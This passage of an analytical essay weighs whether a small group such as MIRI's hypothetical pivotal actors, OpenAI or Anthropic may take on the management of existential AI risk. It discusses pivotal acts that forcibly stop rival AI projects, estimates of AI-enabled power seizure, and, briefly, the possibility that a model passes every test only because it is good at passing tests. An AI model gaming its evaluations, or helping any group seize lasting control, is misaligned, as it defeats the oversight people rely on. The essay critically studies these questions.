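# Whether a small group may take on the management of existential risk from technology, and what it would owe everyone else

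## The three questions and what they mean

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom first defined the term in his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*. The man-made risks usually cited are nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). No world body has clear authority to decide who may build these technologies or on what terms. In practice, whoever has the technology decides, and so far that has been a few laboratories, companies and governments.

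Defining existential catastrophe as extinction alone is too narrow. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, lists outcomes that could be about as bad even though people survived them. A nuclear war or pandemic might leave the survivors at subsistence level for good, or an oppressive regime might use advanced technology to take permanent control of the world. The second possibility complicates this report's question, because a small group that sets out to prevent one existential catastrophe could cause another by becoming such a regime. Greaves also notes that people living just after such a takeover could not be certain it was permanent. The definition Greaves leans towards avoids this problem because it depends on how much an event lowers the expected value of the future, given the evidence at the time. Under that definition, a takeover that looked very likely to last would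 count as a catastrophe on the day it happened, even if the regime fell ten years later.

Most technologies mainly endanger their users, and other people can keep their distance, but a few put everyone at risk. In 1942 about eight physicists at Berkeley considered whether an atomic explosion might start a nuclear reaction in the nitrogen of the air and set the atmosphere on fire. Hans Bethe found this extremely unlikely, colleagues at Los Alamos confirmed his finding in detail, and the first test went ahead in July 1945. The physicists were right, but everyone on Earth had a stake in the calculation and almost no one knew of it. The usual remedies for imposing a risk on others would also fail in such a case. Sundaram (2023) points out in *Existential Risk and Science Governance* that no insurer could pay out after humanity has gone extinct.

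### Three separate questions

Can humanity govern such a technology collectively, through institutions that give the affected states or peoples a recognised say? If not, may a small group do so instead? What would that group owe everyone else?

Answering one of these questions does not settle the next. If humanity cannot manage existential risk from technology, it does not follow that a small group can, and a group that steps in might add to the danger. If humanity could manage the risk given twenty years, that would not help with a danger due in two, so the case for a few people acting in the meantime stays open. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, describes this mismatch in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026). He warns that AI could go from "an amusing toy" to the equivalent of a country of geniuses in the years that Congress can take to act.

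Establishing that a small group may act does not settle whether it must publish what it does, compensate the people it harms or give up control afterwards. A group that acts without the right to do so has obligations too. A company that had no right to start building a dangerous system, but did so anyway, still owes something to the people it endangers, and probably more than a company that had permission.

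### Who counts as a small group

A small group here means any group far smaller than the population its decision affects. For example, the inner leadership of a country of 300 million is a small group when its decision affects eight billion people.

| Kind of group | Why the decision falls to it | What it can do alone | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A circle of scientists | Its members understand the work first | Halt its own experiments and ask colleagues to do the same | Employers, funders, governments |
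| A company | It owns the systems and employs the experts | Build, delay or withhold its own products | Chiefly its own government |
| One government | It commands police, courts and an army | Compel people at home and threaten those abroad | Voters and courts, where they function; rival states |
| A coalition of a few states | Its members hold most of the technology | Bind its members and put pressure on everyone else | Members that leave; other powerful states |

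Stefan Torges's *Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026) estimates a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that AI far beyond human ability arrives this century and reliably obeys the people who control it. Most of that risk involves a head of government. Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company make up about 8 of the 23 points. Torges describes these as gut estimates joined to a simple model, and the exact figures deserve little weight. The reason for ranking company-only routes lower is more persuasive. Their main obstacle is the company's home government, which is well placed to notice the company's growing power and strong enough to end it. A company and a government can also work together, and one of Torges's two largest routes has a democratic head of government teaming up with a leading AI company.

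A coalition of states looks least like a small group, and its members may feel that it is collective governance, but outsiders do not. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on how many missiles each could keep. The agreement may have made everyone safer, but people in Brazil or Indonesia had no say in it.

### What "taking responsibility" can mean

People who say that someone must take responsibility for a dangerous technology may mean very different things. The mildest is withholding one's own work. In 1974 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and colleagues asked scientists to "voluntarily defer" certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms until a conference could discuss the hazards. Nobody had been harmed, and as far as anyone can tell, the field complied. Such restraint imposes little on outsiders, but the terms on which work resumes can impose much more.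 Few outsiders attended the conference, held at Asilomar in California in 1975. Sundaram counts some 150 molecular biologists, a handful of non-practising lawyers and one bioethicist. The agenda left out biological warfare and gene therapy, yet the recommendations became the basis for much of the regulation that followed.

Anthropic is a smaller and more recent case. According to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026), the company has delayed the first main stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its own security and the model's behaviour. Anthropic set the terms of the delay, and its rivals are carrying on.

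Custody goes further, in that a custodian holds and develops the technology, with the declared aim of keeping it safe on behalf of others. Outsiders take no orders from the custodian, but its mistakes harm them. So does a subtler effect that Amodei (2026) concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which is that a careful company has more influence on its competitors when it leads, but by leading it speeds up the whole field.

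The most intrusive meaning is stopping others by force or threat, such as by sabotaging a rival's laboratory or destroying its computers. In AI debates this is usually called a "pivotal act", one large action that ends or greatly reduces the danger. It takes away a freedom that outsiders had. A custodian that gets far enough ahead can also become an enforcer with the staff it already has.

### Power, permission and authority

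Suppose a company could switch off every rival's data centre tomorrow. Having that power does not settle whether the company may use it, or whether the rivals would be wrong to switch their data centres back on.

Philosophers have names for these differences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) begins with de facto authority, which a state has when it keeps order and people generally obey because many of them believe it is entitled to obedience. A body with a "liberty to rule" is morally justified in giving orders and enforcing them, but people need not have a duty to obey or even to refrain from interfering. A normative power to impose duties is stronger: when a legitimate legislature sets a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, drivers acquire a new duty. A full right to rule combines the liberty and the power with a claim on the subjects that they do their part.

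Almost anyone would agree that a passer-by may tackle a man about to drop a match into a gas main, but this permission does not include the authority to write the street's fire code. Much of the case for action by a few is an emergency argument of this kind, and if it succeeds it supports a single act. Keeping a technology contained for years takes inspections, bans and penalties, which require authority to bind others. Thomas Hobbes and David Hume thought that securing enough peace and public benefit could itself ground such authority, but most theorists require more, such as consent. The dispute matters here because saving everyone's life would be about as large as a public benefit could be.

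Legitimacy is the standing that makes it right for a body to decide for others, as distinct from its power to do so. In *Legitimacy*, Bagg and Knight (2014) ask why anyone is allowed to tell anyone else what to do. Social scientists often use the word descriptively, for a regime that its people accept. A poll can measure that acceptance without showing that it is justified.

Accountability is an arrangement by which outsiders can learn what a group did, judge it and impose consequences. Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, distinguish judgment by the people who entrusted the group with its power from judgment by the people its actions affect. Nobody entrusted a self-appointed group with its power, so only the people it affects are left to judge it. Grant and Keohane also separate accountability from checks and balances. Checks require someone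 else's cooperation before an act, as with a president's veto. Accountability comes afterwards, as with impeachment, and restrains people beforehand only through their fear of it. Nobody could hold a group accountable after an extinction, so for the worst outcomes, people have to judge the steps that lead there, such as near misses, broken promises and concealed test results.

### Why AI is the present test case

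Superintelligence means AI much more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers, or people generally, intend. It matters whose intentions the system follows. Torges counts the problem as solved when AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend, and the 23% estimate assumes this. Solving alignment in that sense removes the danger that nobody controls the AI, but the wrong people could still control it.

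The acute risk period is the time during which some actor could cause an existential catastrophe and nothing reliably prevents it. In AI debates, it starts when someone can build a system able to destroy the world, and estimates of how long humanity could survive in it range from months to a few years. The philosopher Toby Ord uses a wider version in *Existential risk and the future of humanity*. He thinks humanity has been on a cliff-edge path since the mid-twentieth century, and expects this to last a few centuries at most, until people either reduce the risk to a sustainable level or destroy themselves. Humanity would have time to build new institutions if the period lasted centuries, but might not if it lasted two years.

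Governments owned nuclear weapons from the start, but private companies are building the most capable AI, which their own leaders call dangerous. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on "super intelligence" that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei views the accord more favourably, saying it advocates steps close to Anthropic's practice of giving outside evaluators employee-level access. But Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, observes that audits go to the companies' own boards and that no public authority receives reports or can impose sanctions. By Grant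 and Keohane's test, that makes executives answerable to the people who appointed them but gives the people at risk no way to hold them to account.

In the United States, at least, many of those people want something else. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites a poll in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 63% favoured pausing AI development and data-centre construction until safeguards are in place.

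### Three positions

One position is that a few people must act if no one else can. Nate Soares (2022), in *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, would prefer a competent worldwide effort, sees none, and concludes that the task "falls to whoever happens to find themselves at ground zero". He thinks such a group should end the acute risk period and then leave the shape of the future to others. People who hold this view need not be hostile to governments. Soares's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), turned to policy work in 2023 because it had come to think governments might act after all.

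Another position is custody by a careful developer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that declining to build AI hands it to authoritarian powers or forgoes its benefits, that building it too fast is reckless, and that a company can take a middle way. Amodei now wants legislation to support that approach. OpenAI's leaders take a similar position in *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), where they say they will keep building but want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

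The remaining position is that only public institutions may take on the task. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Hélène Landemore (2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of AI laboratories and national governments.

The three camps disagree partly about facts. They differ on whether shared institutions can be established before the danger arrives, and on how far anyone should trust a well-meaning group that works under rivalry and secrecy. They also disagree morally about whether averting a catastrophe gives anyone permission to endanger or coerce people who never agreed. Finally, they differ on whether a group that had won such power would ever give it back. Soares is fairly confident that it would, arguing that people sane and competent enough to solve alignment would also want to pass the decision on. Under Landemore's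 proposal, nobody would have to rely on a group giving up power, because the assembly would decide the pace from the start.

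## The view that a few people must act if no one else can

Soares wrote *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* in October 2022 to respond to people who asked whether a small part of humanity should get so much control over the future. They raised this objection when he said that some people would probably need to carry out a pivotal act, and some also raised it against building aligned AI at all. Soares accepts much of the objection and calls it morally imperative that a small group not directly decide how the future goes, but he still thinks a small group will have to act.

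### Soares's argument, step by step

The argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A healthy and competent worldwide collaboration would be the best way to steer the arrival of AGI.
2. No such collaboration exists, and a single global project is out of reach.
3. If nobody intervenes, someone will build an AGI that destroys the world.
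4. Whoever is in a position to prevent this when the time comes therefore has to do it.
5. Those people must not use their position to decide what the future looks like. They should end the danger, then pass the larger questions to a process that leaves room for moral progress.

On step 2, Soares doubts that committees could steer AGI well because of how committee-run institutions perform today. But he isn't advising anyone to give up on governments, since he says in a footnote that more modest efforts at coordination "may well succeed", and he supports them.

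The argument depends mostly on step 4, where Soares says the task "falls to" certain people. This could be a prediction that only people at the scene will be able to do anything, or it could mean that they are permitted or obliged to act. Soares needs at least the permission, which rests on the moral premise that saving everyone's life can justify acting without everyone's consent. Few people would dispute that premise stated this baldly, but they might dispute everything that comes before the act. A group has to spend years building the power to stop every AGI project in the world, and in Soares's scenario it does so by building AGI, which is the danger it wants to prevent.

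To explain step 5, Soares asks readers to imagine that the Romans had fixed their morals in place for good 2,000 years ago. A society, government or company that did the same today would be making a similar mistake. Once the danger has passed, he wants people to reflect before they make any lasting decision, though only for as long as they need.

Critics reply that no process for handing over the future is neutral, because whoever picks the process has already favoured some values over others. Some readers make nearly the opposite complaint, that decisions should be good and it doesn't matter how many people make them. Soares can answer both by pointing to the word "directly", since a group can choose a process without deciding its result, though that is still a lot of power for a group that nobody chose.

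### What counts as a pivotal act

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, introduced the term "pivotal act" and wanted it to have a narrow meaning. *Pivotal act*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, defines it as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. In practice, researchers use the term for a good event that changes the situation so much that it secures a good outcome or makes one far more likely.

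The definition is deliberately "guarded" because people are tempted to stretch the term to cover whatever they already work on. Someone with a grant for AI safety might write a paper about self-driving trucks and unemployment. They could argue that unemployment slows growth, that slow growth makes countries hostile, and that hostile countries are more likely to race each other to build AI. Each link may be real, but the paper's effect on human survival would be tiny.

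Arbital uses a card game to show how much an act must change to count as pivotal. Someone deals cards until an ace appears. A red ace stands for a superintelligence that turns out well, and a black ace for one that ends in catastrophe. Changing the aces from 10% red to 90% red would be pivotal. Improving even odds of a red ace by a single percentage point would be well worth doing, but it would not be pivotal. Curing cancer would not be pivotal either, because the dealing would continue. Even a unified world government that closely monitored dangerous technologies counts only as a borderline case.

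A pivotal act does not have to involve destruction, such as sabotaging a rival's laboratory. In one of Arbital's examples, a limited AI builds a device that scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs them as software at 10,000 times normal speed. One week in the outside world would give them about 190 years to work on alignment. They might still fail, but they would be working much faster than everyone racing to build AGI.

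It might not stay so gentle. If the fifty succeed within the week, their rivals will still be building, and the group's solution will not by itself stop them. The group would have to persuade its rivals, overtake them or shut them down. Fifty people with a two-century head start would be very hard for anyone outside to restrain.

The definition also includes only attempts that succeed. The statement that a pivotal act would greatly improve humanity's prospects is therefore true more or less by definition, and it does not justify any particular attempt. A group can intend a pivotal act but cannot be sure of achieving one, so people outside it need to know what it may attempt and at what risk of failure.

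### The fire brigade that does not hold a vote

Defenders of this view sometimes compare the group to a fire brigade, which puts out the fire before asking for everyone's input.

Much of this is fair. A fire leaves no time to consult the residents, and they all want roughly the same thing. The firefighters' job is also narrow. They may break down a door, but they do not get to choose the next tenants, which is the restraint that Soares asks for in step 5. Defenders likewise limit the emergency to preventing something from killing everyone soon, and do not include ending cancer or hunger.

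The comparison with firefighters fails because no public has authorised a group planning a pivotal act in the way a town authorises its fire brigade. Firefighters can act without a vote because their town set up the brigade, pays for it, decides what it may break and can dismiss the chief.

A closer analogy is a neighbour with a bucket in a town with no fire brigade. Surely the neighbour may go in. But house fires are sudden, and Soares was describing a danger he expected in the future. People who foresee a fire and know the town has no brigade can ask the town to set one up. If they never ask, they cannot claim afterwards that there was no time. Their case for acting alone is stronger if they ask and the town refuses, though the town may have refused because it does not believe there will be a fire.

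The AI case also differs from a house fire because residents can see flames, whereas informed people disagree about whether AI will cause a catastrophe at all. Someone who breaks down a stranger's door because he has calculated that the house will burn has a weaker justification than someone who smells smoke. The people best placed to carry out a pivotal act would also be AI developers, who are creating the risk by Soares's own account.

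Defenders accept that a pivotal act fails if it only delays disaster, so it would have to begin an indefinite halt to everyone else's AGI projects. The group would then be setting lasting rules for everyone else, which requires more than permission to act in a temporary emergency such as a fire.

### Jonas and the benign tyranny

The fear that free societies may be unable to save themselves is older than the debate about AI. Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher, set it out in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). Dinneen explains in *Hans Jonas’s Noble ‘Heuristics of Fear’* (2014) that Jonas worried less about nuclear war, which he thought ordinary fear would mostly prevent, than about slow ecological ruin. Jonas thought rising production, consumption and population could carry humanity past the limits of nature without frightening anyone, because people do not fear for distant descendants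 as they fear for themselves.

Jonas therefore wanted people to cultivate that fear by imagining the worst and giving predictions of doom priority over predictions of bliss. He called this a "heuristics of fear" and based it on the rule that nobody may ever gamble with the existence of humanity as a whole. Future people cannot agree to their own non-existence, and Jonas thought it almost insane to assume that they would.

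Jonas doubted that democracies could follow this rule, because he thought people with comfortable lives were unlikely to make voluntary sacrifices for poorer nations or for people not yet born. He wondered whether a "well-intentioned, well-informed tyranny possessed of the right insights" might do better. His best candidate was a Marxism stripped of its utopian dreams, which he thought could inspire frugality and sacrifice. He also considered whether leaders might have to use what Plato called a "noble lie", a falsehood told to the public for a good purpose.

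Scholars dispute whether Jonas was recommending any of this. Dinneen reports that Richard Wolin drew attention to the tyranny Jonas contemplates in the book's political chapters, which Wolin thought readers had neglected. Kerry Whiteside reads these chapters as a case for ecological authoritarianism, and faults Jonas for comparing real democracies with an idealised communism. Chernilo (2017), in *Responsibility*, thinks that Jonas opposed openly authoritarian regimes but favoured a benevolent technocracy as the lesser evil, partly because central planning in the socialist countries impressed him more than it should have. Vittorio Hösle, by contrast, admires the subtlety of the passage on Machiavelli and Plato and calls it a "grandiose blend" of the two traditions.

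Dinneen argues that Jonas describes the tyranny as a warning, to frighten people into restraining themselves while they still have a choice. There is good evidence for this. Jonas wrote that people prophesy doom to prevent it, so being wrong may be to their credit. He examined how actual communist states had performed, and he suspected that relying on the noble lie might mean underestimating people, who could perhaps bear the truth. But he also wrote that the solution lay in restraint, "freely if possible, compelled if necessary". A threat of tyranny works only on readers who think someone might carry it out. Dinneen is probably right about Jonas's purpose, but Jonas seems to have accepted compulsion as a last resort.

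Jonas's reasoning only partly supports someone who agrees with Soares. Jonas asks people to act on the mere possibility of catastrophe, while Soares thinks catastrophe is likely, so Jonas's reasoning would justify drastic measures far more often. But Jonas also forbids gambling with humanity's existence, and a group trying to prevent catastrophe is bound by that rule too. It would break the rule if it ran a powerful AI it only half understood to stop others from doing so.

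Chernilo also objects that if future people's ability to govern themselves is valuable enough to preserve, as Jonas believed, it is hard to see why people alive today should lose theirs. Soares tries to avoid this problem by having the group hand over its power as soon as the danger ends. MIRI, the organisation he belongs to, also rejects the noble lie and treats candour with the public as part of its strategy.

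### What has to be true for the view to hold

Even someone who accepts the moral argument has to believe four things about the world before it supports action by a few:

- Disaster is nearly certain if nobody intervenes.
- There is too little time for public institutions to prevent it.
- Some group can intervene without causing a disaster itself.
- That group will step back afterwards.

The near-certainty of catastrophe matters because intervening is itself dangerous. Acting lowers the risk only if catastrophe, including permanent tyranny, is less likely when the group acts than when it holds back. If the probability of catastrophe is 70% when the group acts, acting improves humanity's odds if the probability would otherwise be 95%, but makes catastrophe seven times as likely if it would otherwise be 10%.

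Yudkowsky and Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, put p very high. A review in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, found the book's central thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions. A reader who puts p at 10% could agree with every moral claim in Soares's essay and still want the group not to act.

Commenters on Soares's essay discussed whether there is time. One pointed out that Britain proposed a ban on biological weapons in August 1968 and that states signed the convention in 1972. New START, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, took about two years. Rob Bensinger, who helped edit the essay, was less hopeful. He expected only a year, or perhaps five, between AI that matches top scientists and AI that far surpasses them, and he thought most plans for governing AI would need about fifty years.

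The two are measuring from different starting points. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, the median respondent expected AGI in nine years. A treaty on the 1968 timetable would easily fit into nine years, but it might not if governments waited until AI had caught up with the scientists. How short time is therefore depends partly on when governments begin.

The premise that some group could act safely is the hardest to defend. Yudkowsky wrote in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that nobody had found an act that a harmlessly weak AI could perform and that would also stop every other dangerous project. An AI powerful enough to stop them would no longer be too weak to do harm. Andrew Critch, who objects to planning for pivotal acts, quotes the passage with approval in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*. The group would therefore need to solve alignment first, and Soares thinks that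 by far the most likely outcome is that people fail at it and destroy themselves.

A stronger argument that disaster is nearly certain also gives more reason to doubt that a small group could safely prevent it. Soares thinks disaster is likely because people do not know how to align a powerful AI, and that same ignorance makes a safe rescue unlikely. Both premises could hold if one group got far ahead of everyone else on alignment while the others kept building powerful AI anyway. That could happen, but it would cover far fewer people than "whoever happens to find themselves at ground zero".

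Soares expects such a group to step back, partly because solving alignment would take sanity and competence, and partly because the alignment researchers he knows take egalitarianism and moral humility for granted. This is somewhat reassuring about a group that really has solved alignment. But a group that wrongly believed it had done so would not have demonstrated that sanity and competence, and it might be just as eager to act. The researchers Soares describes also had not yet held the kind of power he expects them to give up.

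### From a pivotal act to an international halt

MIRI has changed its mind before. Its founders set it up in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that a smarter AI would also be more moral. Yudkowsky concluded that this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the organisation turned to alignment. In December 2020 Soares wrote that the research push MIRI had begun in 2017 had "largely failed".

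MIRI says that until it turned to policy in 2023, it had much more hope in an "AI-alignment-mediated solution" to the spread of AGI than in a worldwide ban, which faced obvious obstacles. Then its hope that anyone would solve alignment in time fell further, and the public and policymakers took the danger more seriously than it had expected. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) describes the new aim as agreements between governments to put the brakes on frontier AI "for a very long time". In November 2025 its governance team published a draft treaty, which MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents as one example of how states could prohibit superintelligence.

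By then Yudkowsky and Soares denied that any group could do the job. *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rejects even a single project run by all nations together. They write that a team of alchemists cannot turn lead into gold any better than one alchemist can. They also distrust the managers of such a project. The operators at Chernobyl and the NASA officials who launched the space shuttle Challenger both went ahead after three delays, when a fourth would have been embarrassing. The head of a world AI laboratory might have to refuse thousands of tempting proposals over decades.

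Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to companies. According to The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*, he told the New York Times that OpenAI's management is noticeably worse than the rest of the field and some of Anthropic's employees are noticeably better. He thinks this makes no difference and the law should treat them all the same.

They mostly abandoned the hope that a few people could safely act for everyone, not the principle that a few may do so. Their reasons concern what is feasible. If nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, the people at ground zero can do nothing useful there except stop.

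Yudkowsky's *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) comes closer to an objection of principle. He wrote it after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Yudkowsky distinguishes lawful force, which people can predict and avoid, from unlawful violence, which they cannot, and says the difference is important to him. But his main argument against unlawful violence is that it would not work. If one company closed, its researchers would move to other companies and its rivals would buy the chips, so a ban has to apply everywhere. This is a strong argument against attacking a company or a person, but it does not apply to the case Soares described in 2022, in which a single act would stop every project at once.

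The proposed halt also keeps part of the older view. Yudkowsky imagines North Korea stealing chips and building an unmonitored data centre. He argues that the United States and China should then warn it to shut the site down, and destroy the site with conventional weapons if diplomacy fails, even if North Korea had never signed anything. A few governments would be using force on an outsider to prevent human extinction, although they would have announced the rule beforehand and would apply it to everyone.

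Yudkowsky and Soares have become warier of discussing what the winner of a race to superintelligence should do with it. In 2022, Soares wanted many more people to ask how a small group could use such power without causing a tragedy. In *Aligned to whom?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, he and Yudkowsky call the question a trap for now, because leaders who see superintelligence as a prize will race to win it. If humanity ever learns to aim a superintelligence, they think it should pursue what all living humans would want if they knew more and were more like the people they wish to be.

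Suppose one group solved alignment before any treaty was in force. The main reason for the halt, that nobody can build superintelligence safely, would no longer hold for that group, and Soares's 2022 argument would apply again.

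## The view that a careful developer should hold the technology in trust

Soares leaves the task to whoever happens to be at ground zero, but some AI developers have set out to be there. They argue that someone will build very powerful AI whatever they do, so it is better for cautious people to get there early, learn how to make it safe and help shape the rules. kouteiheika, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, quotes a statement of Anthropic's position that calls this "a calculated bet" that assumes powerful AI is "coming regardless".

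Sam Altman made this argument to Elon Musk in May 2015, before OpenAI existed, in an email that became public during Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He wrote that humanity would almost certainly develop AI anyway, and that someone other than Google should do it first. In 2021 a group of former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, hoping to be more careful still. The same reasoning has produced two of the leading competitors. Murgia (2026), in *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, blames the split between them for a race-like dynamic towards ever more powerful models.

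The claim that powerful AI is coming regardless is truer of any one company's choice than of all the companies' choices together. If one of five leading developers closed, the other four would carry on, so each can honestly say that its departure would change little. But if all five stopped, powerful AI would probably arrive much later. It would arrive without any one company largely because the others keep building it, and they make the same argument for doing so.

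### OpenAI's promise to step aside

OpenAI's Charter, published in 2018, says that the company's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary, such as a trustee, must put someone else's interests before its own. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It also says that OpenAI must be at the cutting edge of AI, because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough.

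In the most unusual clause of its charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI made the promise because it worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for precautions. One would expect such a promise from a company that cared only about the outcome. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* cited the clause, together with a cap on shareholders' returns, as part of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. OpenAI has since dropped the cap.

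The clause always left a lot to OpenAI's discretion. OpenAI would judge whether a rival was value-aligned and how close it was to building AGI, and would settle the details case by case.

By late 2026 the promise is mostly a formality. OpenAI still had the Charter on its website in June, but *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April, sets out five principles that do not include the promise, and Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer rival. OpenAI's public policy agenda (2026), published in June, says the five new principles guide its work. Altman promises to be open about "when, how, and why" the company's principles change, but does not mention the pledge. The nearest replacement is an expectation that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further, but it does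 not specify what would require this or commit OpenAI to stop competing.

The omission matters more than it would have in 2018, because a rival that might qualify now exists. Mills (2026) writes in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency to AI* that many people think Anthropic leads at the frontier. OpenAI could reasonably deny that Anthropic is close to AGI in the Charter's sense, or that it is value-aligned. OpenAI has cooperated with its rivals while still competing with them. In September 2026 it disclosed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks, as Yildirim (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*.

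OpenAI has also changed how it talks about competition. Its Charter treated a race as the danger, but in November 2026 OpenAI wrote that competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power. The later view has some merit. If the leading projects had merged as the Charter imagined, nobody would have had to cut corners to win, but one group would have held AGI with no close rival.

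### Anthropic's case for working at the frontier

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues that a safety laboratory needs to build large, potentially dangerous models for its research. The most serious problems might appear only in systems near human level, and some safety methods work only on large models. Researchers also need to see how a method's performance changes as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, Anthropic expects that only people working with them will be able to show it.

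The essay then divides the future into three scenarios:

- In the optimistic one, existing safety techniques are already mostly good enough, and Anthropic's work mainly speeds up the benefits.
- In the intermediate one, catastrophe is possible but a large effort can prevent it, and Anthropic tries to find safe training methods and spread them.
- In the pessimistic one, nobody can make such systems safe, and Anthropic's job is to gather the evidence and "sound the alarm" so that the world's institutions can prevent their development.

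Anthropic promised to act as though it might be in a pessimistic scenario until it had enough evidence otherwise. It would therefore hold the technology in trust only conditionally, since some findings should lead it to give up the project. But Anthropic would decide what counts as enough evidence. It also warns that the worst case might look like the best one until very powerful systems exist, because a model that passes every test may be safe or may only be good at passing tests. Evidence that should end the project could therefore come very late.

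Anthropic still stands by this rationale. The essay was on its website in July 2026, and Amodei wrote in November that the theory of change "remains the same today". He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

Anthropic's conduct has changed more than its rationale. It trained the first version of Claude, its main model, in spring 2022 and chose to use it for safety research before releasing it. It began deploying Claude once the gap with the best public models had narrowed. Four years after training that first version, the company is at the frontier. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, sets out the complaint that Anthropic's leaders repeatedly gave early investors and staff the impression that they would not push the frontier, then pushed it without acknowledging a change of policy. The 2023 essay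 made no such promise. It said that excessive caution would leave safety researchers with systems "far behind the frontier", and called the trade-off difficult. The complaint therefore depends on what people heard in private, which is harder to check.

The scientific reason has also weakened, on Amodei's own account. Amodei says that if AI had been paused in 2023, as some urged, studying alignment on the models of that time would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Amodei calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine" and says that spending an extra year or two studying them could greatly reduce the risk. If so, safety researchers no longer need much stronger models soon. That leaves the competitive reason, that others will build them anyway.

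### What a cautious entrant adds

A careful company speeds up the race, which leaves everyone less time to prepare. It also makes AI safer, both in its own products and in those of rivals that copy its safety practices. Compared with a world without the company, its custody of the technology lowers the overall risk only if the safety gains outweigh the lost time.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of catastrophe would be 30% without the company, and that each year of preparation lost because of the company adds 2 percentage points. The company's safety work removes 6 points if all developers adopt it. If rivals ignore the work, it helps only if this company builds the decisive system. The chance of that is one in four, so the work removes 1.5 points on average. If one year is lost, the company lowers the risk to 26% when all developers adopt its work and raises it to 30.5%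 when rivals ignore it.

| Case | Years of preparation lost | Risk added | Risk removed | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No careful company | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30% |
| Small speed-up, rivals copy the safety work | 1 | 2 points | 6 points | 26% |
| Large speed-up, rivals copy the safety work | 4 | 8 points | 6 points | 32% |
| Small speed-up, rivals ignore the safety work | 1 | 2 points | 1.5 points | 30.5% |

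The company does equally good safety research in the last three rows. Even if it is careful, sincere and technically excellent, it could still leave the world worse off.

Nobody knows the real values. The most useful evidence about the speed-up is inside the companies. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information that could accelerate other developers. That is sensible for a custodian, and METR was still free to publish its broadest conclusions about risk. But the case for the company depends on the size of the speed-up, and the public has to take much of the evidence about it on trust.

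Amodei thinks other companies can be led to copy Anthropic's practices through what he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. He thinks this works to some extent even for a company that is not in the lead. The White House accord provides some public evidence for this, since it recommended steps close to Anthropic's own. But much of the evidence is Amodei's account of his own company's influence.

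Andy Matuschak, in notes on the 2023 essay, asked why other laboratories would pay attention to Anthropic's safety research. He also objected that the essay never discusses incentives, although founders, funders and employees would all gain enormously from going faster. Amodei's recruiting story partly answers the first point. He replies to the second that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or much of its lead. This is relevant, but the incentives remain in place.

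The result of the comparison also depends on the date. Founding a careful company may have been a mistake in 2021, but closing it now might also be a mistake, because its researchers and customers would go to its rivals and the time lost by speeding up the race would not be recovered. Defenders of custody could therefore justify carrying on even if they could not justify the founding. This defence is uncomfortable, because any company that had sped up the race could use it.

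### Limits that the companies would share

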